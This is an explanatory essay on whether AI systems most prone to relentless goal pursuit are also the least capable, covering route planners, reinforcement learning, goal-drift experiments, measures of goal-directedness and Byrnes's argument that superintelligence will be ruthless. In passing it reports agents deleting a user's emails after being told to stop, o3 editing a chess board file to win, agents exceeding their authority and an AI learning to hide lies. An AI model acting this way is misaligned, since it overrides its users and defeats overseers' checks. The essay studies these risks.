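# Are the AI designs most prone to relentless goal pursuit also the least capable?

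## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers programs that choose what to do in very different ways. A route finder compares paths across a map and returns the shortest. A game-playing program may repeat the kinds of move that raised its score in millions of practice games. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast amount of human writing to continue a text as a person might. This training enables it to draft contracts, write software and explain tax law.

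AI safety researchers have long worried about relentless goal pursuit, which means pursuing one objective persistently, by any means that work, and without regard for anything the objective leaves out. For many years, the programs that best fit this description were very narrow, and broad programs fit it poorly. This pattern could reflect a law about intelligence, an accident of the period, or a confusion between how engineers design a system and how they train it.

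Route finding is a clear example of the narrow end. The standard algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), dates from 1968 and grew out of a project to build a mobile robot that planned its own actions. For each place n it reaches, A* adds two numbers: g(n), the distance travelled so far, and h(n), an estimate of the distance left, often the straight line to the destination. It always extends the path with the lowest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). Suppose a driver can leave home by the mill (2 km away, then 6 km in a straight line to the destination) or by the bridge (3 km away, then 4 km). The totals are 8 and 7, so A* tries the bridge first. The road from there turns out to wind for 6 km, which raises the total to 9. The mill's total is now lower, so A* goes back to it, finds a 6.5 km road from there to the destination, and returns that route, which is 8.5 km long.

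A* finds the shortest route on the map as long as its estimates never overstate the remaining distance. It will also send a lorry past a school at home time to save ten metres, because the map holds only distances. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay on how artificial superintelligence (ASI) might behave, contains the joke that A* seems "rather maniacally obsessed with graph traversal", which works because A* can do nothing else.

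A language model can do an enormous range of tasks by comparison, and earlier ones held on to a goal rather loosely. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as low carbon emissions, and the models then received news items and emails favouring another, such as profit. All four showed some goal drift, the tendency to move away from an original goal over time. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the strongest possible drift. Yet the best model kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

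That half of the contrast is now dated. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same trading job, and the models kept to the goal for 30 rounds, apart from small fluctuations. Several drifted only after taking over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted, and they continued in the same direction. So drift depends on the model and on what it has just read, and it may not be a lasting feature of language models. Menon and colleagues add that an agent that never gives up a goal may be harder to correct.

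### How each kind of system chooses

A* is a planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions for one that reaches a stated goal. The programmer supplies the map and the goal. A chess engine is a planner with an opponent. It searches through its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its replies to those, then plays the move that leaves it best off against strong play.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent can start without a model of its environment. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and moves to a new state s′. Training makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. The aim is to find the policy, a rule from states to actions, with the highest expected total reward over the whole run.

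Suppose such an agent is in a maze where it earns 10 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 point per step. At one junction, the right-hand corridor reaches the exit in 2 steps and the left-hand one in 5. A model-free agent learns what to do without a separate predictive model. After enough attempts, it values right at 8 and left at 5, so it goes right. A model-based agent also learns a map of the maze and plans with it. If someone then blocks the right-hand corridor, the model-based agent marks the wall on its map and turns left on the next attempt, while the model-free agent keeps turning right until repeated failures have lowered the value of right below 5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now use learned models of this kind successfully with language models.

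An agent can seem to pursue goals without having a model. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares model-based RL to what psychologists call purposeful behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to, and model-free RL to habit, which a stimulus sets off. A commenter objects that powerful model-free agents also look fairly goal-directed, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The post itself borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which one tic-tac-toe program searches ahead for the best move and another looks the move up in a giant table. The two programs play identically because the table stores the results of an earlier search. For a model-free agent, that earlier search was training.

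Imitative learning trains a system to produce what skilled humans would produce in the same situation, without using a reward. If the system is trained on a thousand people walking through the maze, 900 of whom turn right at the junction, it will turn right about nine times in ten. If all the walkers stepped around a flower bed, the system will too, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Language models are first trained this way, to predict the next token in human writing.

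Developers then apply RL to the imitator. Suppose the model writes ten versions of a small program and three pass an automatic test. Training makes the steps that led to those three more likely, and developers repeat this over many problems. Where no test exists, a second model trained on human ratings can supply the reward. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of work by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

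A language model agent is a language model in a loop with tools and memory. If asked to find a free afternoon next week, the model writes a command to open the calendar, other software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it writes that it has finished. Such an agent can also do a route finder's job. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent cross a grid to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Its performance depended on how hard the grid was, whereas A* would have found a shortest path every time. The researchers also found that the model contained a coarse map of the agent's position and the goal, so something like a planner's map can form in a system that nobody designed as a planner.

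### Four properties that can come apart

Relentless goal pursuit combines four traits, which are a single fixed objective, a search for whatever scores highest on it, persistence against obstacles, and indifference to anything the objective omits. Many systems have only some of these traits. For example, a simple robot can get out of many mazes by following the wall on its right. It has a fixed objective and persists, but it doesn't compare alternatives.

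Persistence and indifference are the easiest terms to confuse. Suppose a user asks an agent for a table at a full restaurant. A persistent agent tries the waiting list, then other evenings, then the restaurant next door. If it is also indifferent, it cancels a stranger's booking. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes this second pattern in commercial agents, which can keep a legitimate goal and still use workarounds that exceed their authority for the task.

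An agent can also persist without a stable objective. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real inbox and told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The inbox was large, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and kept going after Yue told it to stop.

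Menon and colleagues showed the same puzzle more clearly by changing a trading agent's goal halfway through a run. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, which looks like persistence if judged by the first instruction but drift if judged by the second.

A system's indifference does harm only if the system has the means to act on it. A chess engine takes nothing but the position into account, but it can only play moves. A language model agent can use a whole computer. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model, when told to beat a much stronger chess engine, edited the file that stored the board.

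### Three kinds of capability

Capability, meaning what a system can achieve, also covers three different things. Peak skill is how well a system does its best task, range is how many kinds of task it can do, and length of unaided work is how long a job it can finish without human help. Goal-directedness is different from all three, because it is how fully a system uses its abilities toward a given goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures it separately and finds that most models score below the maximum.

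Task length is usually measured by the task-completion time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take the expert two hours. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put o3 at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. Newer models have since come out, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that capabilities are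 getting harder to measure as they rise.

The ability to work over a long horizon on one kind of task does not always carry over to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Models also lag in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year before.

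The table sets four systems against the four properties and the three kinds of capability. The entries are rough.

| | Route finder (A*) | Chess engine (Stockfish) | Game-playing RL agent (OpenAI Five) | Language model agent (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed objective | Yes, lowest path cost | Yes, the best-scoring position | Yes, the reward in training | Comes from instructions; can change or drift |
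| Search for whatever scores highest | On every run | On every move | Mostly during training | Partly, through RL and through reasoning before acting |
| Persistence | Until it finds a route or exhausts the map | Until the game ends | Until the game ends | Varies; sometimes past an order to stop |
| Indifference to what the objective omits | Complete | Complete | Complete, within the game | Partial and uneven |
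| Peak skill | Perfect on its one problem | Far above any human | Level with top professionals or better | Expert or better in some fields, poor in others |
| Range | One problem | One game | One game | Very wide |
| Length of unaided work | One query | One game | One game | Hours to days on well-defined tasks |

The pattern behind the question appears in the rows for range and length. It disappears for peak skill, since the chess engine pursues a single goal as relentlessly as a program can and no human can beat it. Four systems also can't show whether the way a system chooses actions causes the pattern, because Stockfish and a language model agent also differ in training data, computing power and their designers' purpose.

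### Three candidate answers

The rigidity answer is that relentless pursuit makes systems less capable. Most useful work comes with unwritten conditions, and a system that tracks only one number will miss them, so it does well only at tasks like chess, where that number captures everything that matters. Experiments that held data and computing power equal would support this answer if the more single-minded system could do fewer kinds of task or failed sooner on long ones. A system that learned to do more kinds of task while staying just as single-minded would count against it.

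The outcomes answer is that ability comes from pursuing outcomes. The technical term is consequentialism, which in an algorithm means choosing actions by their predicted or rewarded results and implies nothing about ethics. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* defends a strong form of this answer, in which imitation cannot carry a system far beyond what humans have already written. On that view, the old pattern held only because imitation was ahead for a time. The case for this answer would be stronger if abilities beyond the human examples appeared with outcome-based training or search and vanished without them, and if indifference grew alongside those abilities. Original work far outside the training text would count against it if the system had learned almost wholly by imitation.

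The training answer is that the danger depends more on what developers show a system and reward it for than on its architecture, meaning the kind of system it is and how it selects actions. A comment beneath the same essay outlines one version, in which a language model that goes through RL might come to pursue outcomes but still have human-like goals, because it started by imitating humans. It would be evidence for the training answer if systems with the same architecture but different training differed widely in indifference. The answer would be wrong if a given architecture produced the same indifference under every training recipe. The trading experiments offer slight support, since families of language models behaved quite differently under the same pressure, though drifting from a goal is different from being dangerous.

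Two of these answers could be true together. Developers are already creating the case that best distinguishes the answers, by training language models with more and more RL on tasks that a machine can check. If the rigidity answer is right, a model will lose range as it becomes more single-minded. If the outcomes answer is right, ability and indifference will rise together. If the training answer is right, ability can rise while indifference goes up or down, depending on what the rewards leave out.

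## Measuring goal pursuit separately from ability

A test of these answers has to measure both how able a system is and how single-mindedly it pursues a goal, which are easy to confuse because they affect the same results. Suppose a user asks two agents for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and both return a fare of £240 when one at £180 exists. The first agent searched all three websites available to it, while the second stopped after three of the forty it could search. A test that records only the fare would score them equally, even though access to more websites would help only the first agent.

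Evaluators distinguish capability from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more capability makes success more likely, or at least no less likely, while a propensity often helps only within a certain range. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious agent that takes the first option and a reckless one that takes the last both earn less on average than an agent that takes the second.

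Goal pursuit plausibly works the same way. An agent can have too little of it and leave the job half done, or too much and cancel a stranger's booking. But there is no standard scale for it yet. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scales for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power, but not for goal-directedness. According to *Instrumental Choices* (2026), most realistic tests of AI agents measure capability.

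### Intelligence as achieving goals

One well-known definition of intelligence combines the two on purpose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment and can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps total reward within the limit.

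Suppose an agent is scored on three simple games, each with a 3-bit description, and on chess, with a 10-bit description. Each simple game has a weight of 1/8, and chess has a weight of 1/1,024. A chess engine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else gets a total of about 0.001. A crude learner that scores 0.4 at each simple game and 0 at chess gets 0.15. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

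The definition therefore gives far more weight to range than to peak skill. It also places no limits on how the agent works internally. A system that earned its rewards by copying skilled people would score as high as one that earned the same rewards by searching for the best action, so we can't tell from the score how either system chooses its actions.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and gives simpler environments more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition scores agents by expected reward using the same initial weights, so AIXI scores highest by design.

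AIXI is therefore not evidence that maximising makes real systems more capable. It does show that a system can, in principle, pursue a goal single-mindedly and still do well across an enormous range of environments. But the reward in each environment already covers everything that counts there, so AIXI never encounters the unwritten conditions that the rigidity answer depends on.

No computer could run AIXI either. K is incomputable, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that if a program could carry out AIXI's calculations, an environment could run the same program, compute AIXI's next prediction and do something else. This would contradict the proof that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter hopes instead for a time-limited version that would match any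 program taking time t per step, while itself taking a fixed multiple of t.

The ranking also depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct weights that give high probability to an environment where any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. With those weights, AIXI follows the policy, however foolish, as long as it expects the policy to earn a little reward. The choice of weights used for scoring can also put AIXI close to the minimum score, or any computable policy close to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the argument for favouring simple environments.

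### Comparing results with ability

Tom Everitt and colleagues took a more practical route in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They estimated what a model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities, and compared that with what it did achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score predicted from ability − random score)

Suppose random actions would earn 20 points on a task, full use of a model's abilities would earn 80, and the model earns 65. Its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. A weaker model that could earn at most 50 points, and does, gets the maximum score of 1 because it uses its full ability, even though it earns fewer points.

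The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. For a 9 cm block, a single reading would typically be off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. In another task, the model was given the heights and had to choose blocks for two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while some of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task added noisy measurement to this harder version.

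To predict a score from ability, the researchers tested each step alone. For the two-block tower, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, adding similar errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result was the score the model would get if it measured as carefully during the full task as it did when measuring was its only task.

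The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025. The models fell short of their predicted scores most clearly when they had to measure, though the gaps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but it took only one and built a poor pair of towers.

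In these tests, the more able models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness was lower. No model solved that longer task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as well as they had in isolation. The order of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of its predicted score.

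The method assumes that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. But models might do worse on large tasks simply because their performance drops as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain their worse performance on large tasks.

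A low score could have several causes. Developers may have trained a model to be brief, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Goal drift could also lower the score, and so could high error incoherence, where much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. All eight models are now old, and the team had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. A more serious limitation for judging danger is that the blocks world contained nothing to damage, so a model could score perfectly whether it was completely indifferent to causing damage or very careful to avoid it.

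### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

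In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time.

1. Choose the action to explain and the goal to test. The action is the direction the mouse takes, and the goal is worth +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Describe how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of success, making it otherwise as random as possible. This is the "maximum entropy" part, and it keeps other assumptions out. The chance of moving toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β sets how reliably the mouse pursues it. A β of 0 gives a coin flip.
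3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
4. Compare this prediction with a coin flip, using the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse did. The goal-based prediction gets 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the coin flip gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two directions to choose from. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's location explains its behaviour equally well.

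MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. They then tested an agent that always acted optimally, enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Its MEG for the stated goal fell because it was now easier to succeed by accident. When they instead calculated MEG for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, it stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares.

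These properties make raw scores hard to compare across tasks. The maximum score grows with the number of moves and the options at each, so a game of 40 moves with 30 options at each could yield a score of up to 136, while the mouse's maximum is 0.69. MEG also doesn't separate effort from ability. A mouse with a cold that always follows its nose, but smells the right direction only 80% of the time, gets the same 0.19 as a healthy mouse that goes the wrong way 20% of the time. However, MEG requires no list of subtasks, and in principle it applies to planners as well as language models, as long as researchers can run other policies in the same environment.

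### Looking inside a model

An agent can also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are, and its behaviour alone won't reveal this. In their grid-world study, Arghal and colleagues looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect. They gave the model a complete map as text and used A* to find the best moves. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

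A key sometimes distracted the model even when it had no use. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward it. The search algorithm A* would not have made that detour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The broad learning that lets a language model attempt almost any task may therefore also distract it.

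To test what information about a grid the model's internal activity contained, the team trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from that activity. The best probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe identified 39.1% on grids of the same size, so the information is present but not in a simple linear form. The probe placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

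The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on this blurry map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Many failures might therefore come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of that 57.9% could be chance, though, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. It's also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe finds. Its moves didn't change when the researchers altered the internal activity in a single layer, only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain points in the text.

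### Whether a goal is in the system or in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of this can measure goal-directedness objectively. Suppose the mouse reliably reaches the cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to hunger, and all of these goals predict the same run through the maze. Adding a second mouse makes measurement even harder, because each animal's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

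Rajcic and Søgaard extend their objection to probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can carry out the same goal in so many ways that no common signature exists. This is evidence against a universal goal detector, but it doesn't contradict the grid-world result, because Arghal and colleagues read the activity of one network and didn't need to find a code shared by many.

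*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that calling a system an agent requires deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If any goal is allowed, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a goal that gives every outcome zero reward fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues concede a similar problem with MEG, which gives every fully predictable system the top score if the "goal" can be the system's own actions.

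I don't think this sinks the measures.

Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we can still tell which of two cars is faster as long as we state the frame and use the same one for both.

Interventions can also rule out many implausible descriptions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If an experimenter rewires a maze so that turning left leads to where the right-hand corridor used to go, a mouse that is after the cheese will learn to turn left. A rock, by contrast, will roll downhill regardless of the consequences. Moving the cheese or swapping it for bread can distinguish some goals that would produce the same behavior in a single run. The result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes and how long the mouse is given to learn.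 Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful in practice, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Everitt and colleagues compared language models only with one another, and Arghal and colleagues compared one model with A*, so neither study can show how architecture affects goal pursuit. To test that, researchers would have to give each system the same goal, defined by the same recorded outcomes, and the same information, actions, computing budget and chances to learn from mistakes. The systems would also need equal ability, or researchers would have to estimate each one's ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did. The test setting matters too. *Instrumental Choices* notes that language models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, which A*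 cannot do.

Indifference to things outside the goal has to be measured separately from goal pursuit. Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver 100 parcels, and there is wet paint across the shortest route that its goal doesn't mention. The number of parcels it delivers, compared with the number its abilities predict, would show how fully it pursues the goal, while tracks in the paint would show what it disregards. Every system's input would have to include the paint, because a planner whose map omits it will drive through it out of ignorance rather than indifference.

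Researchers would then have to vary architecture and training one at a time. They could train the same network on the same delivery records, once to imitate the human drivers and once to maximise parcels delivered, and run each version with and without a search planner. If training is the cause, adding or removing the planner should hardly change the tracks in the paint. If the tracks appeared whenever the planner was running, under both kinds of training, architecture would be the more likely cause.

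## Arguments that ability requires pursuing outcomes

The outcomes answer is mainly about systems far more capable than any researchers can test today, so its defenders rely heavily on argument. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, set out one of the most detailed versions in 2026. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like" AI, which he considers a kind of model-based RL, but he thinks his conclusion holds even if superintelligence comes from language models.

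His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* has four steps.

1. An AI that ran a company for years or founded a new science would be doing something that random actions would almost never achieve. There must be an explanation of how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about results it wants (consequentialism), or it does what a skilled human would do (imitation).
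3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans have already worked out.
4. Superintelligence will therefore draw on consequentialism, which is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. Nobody yet knows how.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean roughly relentless goal pursuit with an objective that leaves out human welfare, among other things. Suppose a programmer rewards an AI whenever its user is happy. A search for the highest score will find the option of drugging the user. If the programmer adds a penalty for lying, the penalty applies only when someone notices the lie, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught.

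*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) uses an ice cream queue to explain how imitation in language models differs from the way people and planners learn from others. If you see Ahmed join the queue and come away with ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream. You won't want to queue unless you already wanted ice cream or wanted to be like Ahmed. A planner likewise learns facts about people that it can use. But a language model that learns to predict what Ahmed does next becomes more likely to do it itself. It therefore picks up the habits of ordinary people, most of whom aren't ruthless, along with their skills.

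### Are there only two explanations?

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is less well supported. When a commenter asked Byrnes for the argument behind it, he conceded that conventional programming can also produce impressive results, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He reasoned that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fair point about current research, but it only weakly supports a claim about every possible AI.

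One alternative proposed in the comments is to have a model think about a problem for a very long time, keep its best work, and train the next version on that. Byrnes expects the mistakes to compound, because a model trained on its own errors becomes more confident in them and builds on them in its next round of thinking. He also assumes that companies are already trying this, so their results should show how well it works.

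A bigger difficulty is that the two explanations overlap. In a comment beneath *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes notes that a model trained only to predict text may well continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If the model is connected to tools, that prediction can become a real attempt to reach a goal. So imitation can produce a system that pursues outcomes, and by Byrnes's account it would pursue them much as a person would. A system therefore becomes ruthless by learning from a score what to pursue and how, not simply by having goals.

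### Can imitation reach new knowledge?

To illustrate the third step, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans developed writing and modern science without outside help. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do anything comparable.

Levoso, a commenter on the essay, objects that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent it too. If language models made no progress in the sealed world, it would be because they imitate humans badly, which is not evidence of a limit on imitation itself.

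Byrnes answers that a practical imitator can copy what a learner does at each stage but not the process of learning. His example in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is an RL agent that learns an Atari video game over a million steps. Every update changes its weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. A language-model-style network is then trained to predict the agent's moves, and its weights are frozen. To keep improving as the agent did, this second network would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the results of a large learning process is to run that process, and a system that does so is no longer imitating.

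Byrnes makes the same point about people. A language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that appears in its training text. In his view, it can't imitate how the person changes over that month well enough to develop a new field.

Perhaps a model could get around this by taking notes. Levoso suggests that clever adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent things if they wrote obsessively. Byrnes imagines a series of such people a century before linear algebra existed, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. The ideas in linear algebra, such as matrices, bases and eigenvectors, depend on one another, and he doubts that anyone could absorb enough of them in an hour to add to them.

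A commenter on the later post thinks this underrates the value of a model's own notes. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't feed results back to earlier ones. But once the model has written a token, every layer can use it. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and start from there next time. RL could also train it to write better explanations. Byrnes replies that the notes would just be like more textbook text. A model that had never encountered linear algebra would have to make sense of them from scratch for every token, and some ideas depend on too many earlier ones for that to work. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning, so the two disagree about whether more scale and training would fix it.

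The commenter also points out that AI may not need to learn this way to transform research, because much remains to be discovered with existing concepts. By July 2026, language models had disproved two famous conjectures, the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Byrnes distinguishes such results from building a new field. He says mathematicians could understand the unit distance result within frameworks they already had, whereas a student needs years to absorb an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

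This defence narrows the argument. If "far beyond human data" now means whole new fields, then the third step allows a largely imitative system to solve problems that every human who tried had failed to solve. The mathematical results don't refute Byrnes, though, because RL was also part of the models' training, and the results alone can't show how much imitation contributed.

### Humans who pursue outcomes without being ruthless

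The obvious objection to the fourth step is that humans pursue outcomes too. Byrnes thinks that human brains choose actions by RL and search, but also that most people really care about others. He imagines a woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter, even though they would gain nothing by it.

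He attributes this to the unusual reward function that evolution gave humans, which has built-in drives for things like friendship and compassion. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), he says that a solution probably exists for AI (AGI means artificial general intelligence) too. But a programmer has to write the reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that produces sincere concern for people. Evolution could try vast numbers of whole learning systems, while AI developers can do only a few large training runs.

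One commenter doubts that developers need to copy the human mechanism. People are good at reading each other, so anyone who only pretended to care about their friends would probably end up with fewer close ones. Natural selection therefore favoured sincerity. Developers could apply similar pressure to AI, and they have better tools for it because they can record everything a system does and rerun the same situation many times. Byrnes replies that a system that only wants approval can act as a sincere one would until it could gain from betrayal. He also doesn't think the pretence would be a strain, since people easily switch between discussing a television show's plot and its actors, which also requires keeping two stories straight.

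That reply seems to prove too much. By the same logic, someone who wanted only to have as many grandchildren as possible could copy every useful thing that loving parents do, so evolution should have filled the world with such people. Byrnes responds with two reasons why it didn't. Evolution had no way to build such an abstract aim into a brain, and humans don't plan well enough over the long term for it to succeed. Both reasons are plausible, but they imply that whether a learner becomes ruthless depends on which motives its learning process can easily instil and how well it plans. So pursuing outcomes doesn't guarantee ruthlessness, and the "default" in the fourth step is a forecast about the rewards developers will choose.

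Another commenter suggests that planning itself could favour good motives. A planner ranks its options by an internal estimate of value, which could in principle depend on learned concepts such as promise-keeping. A planner that exploits errors in its own estimates will also fail at ordinary tasks, so developers have to fix that weakness anyway. The fix may also help ensure that the plans it rates highly for promise-keeping actually keep promises. This is speculative, and the commenter admits that a long search could find plans that score highly on "obedience" without being obedient.

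### Language models with more reinforcement learning

Levoso also objects that developers train language models with more and more RL, which should weaken Byrnes's confidence that imitation supplies their abilities. Byrnes replies by estimating how much each kind of training contributes. Suppose a network with random weights has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a hard problem. Imitation raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling counts as one bit, imitation contributes 322 bits and RL about 10. These numbers are invented, and how much RL adds is an empirical question.

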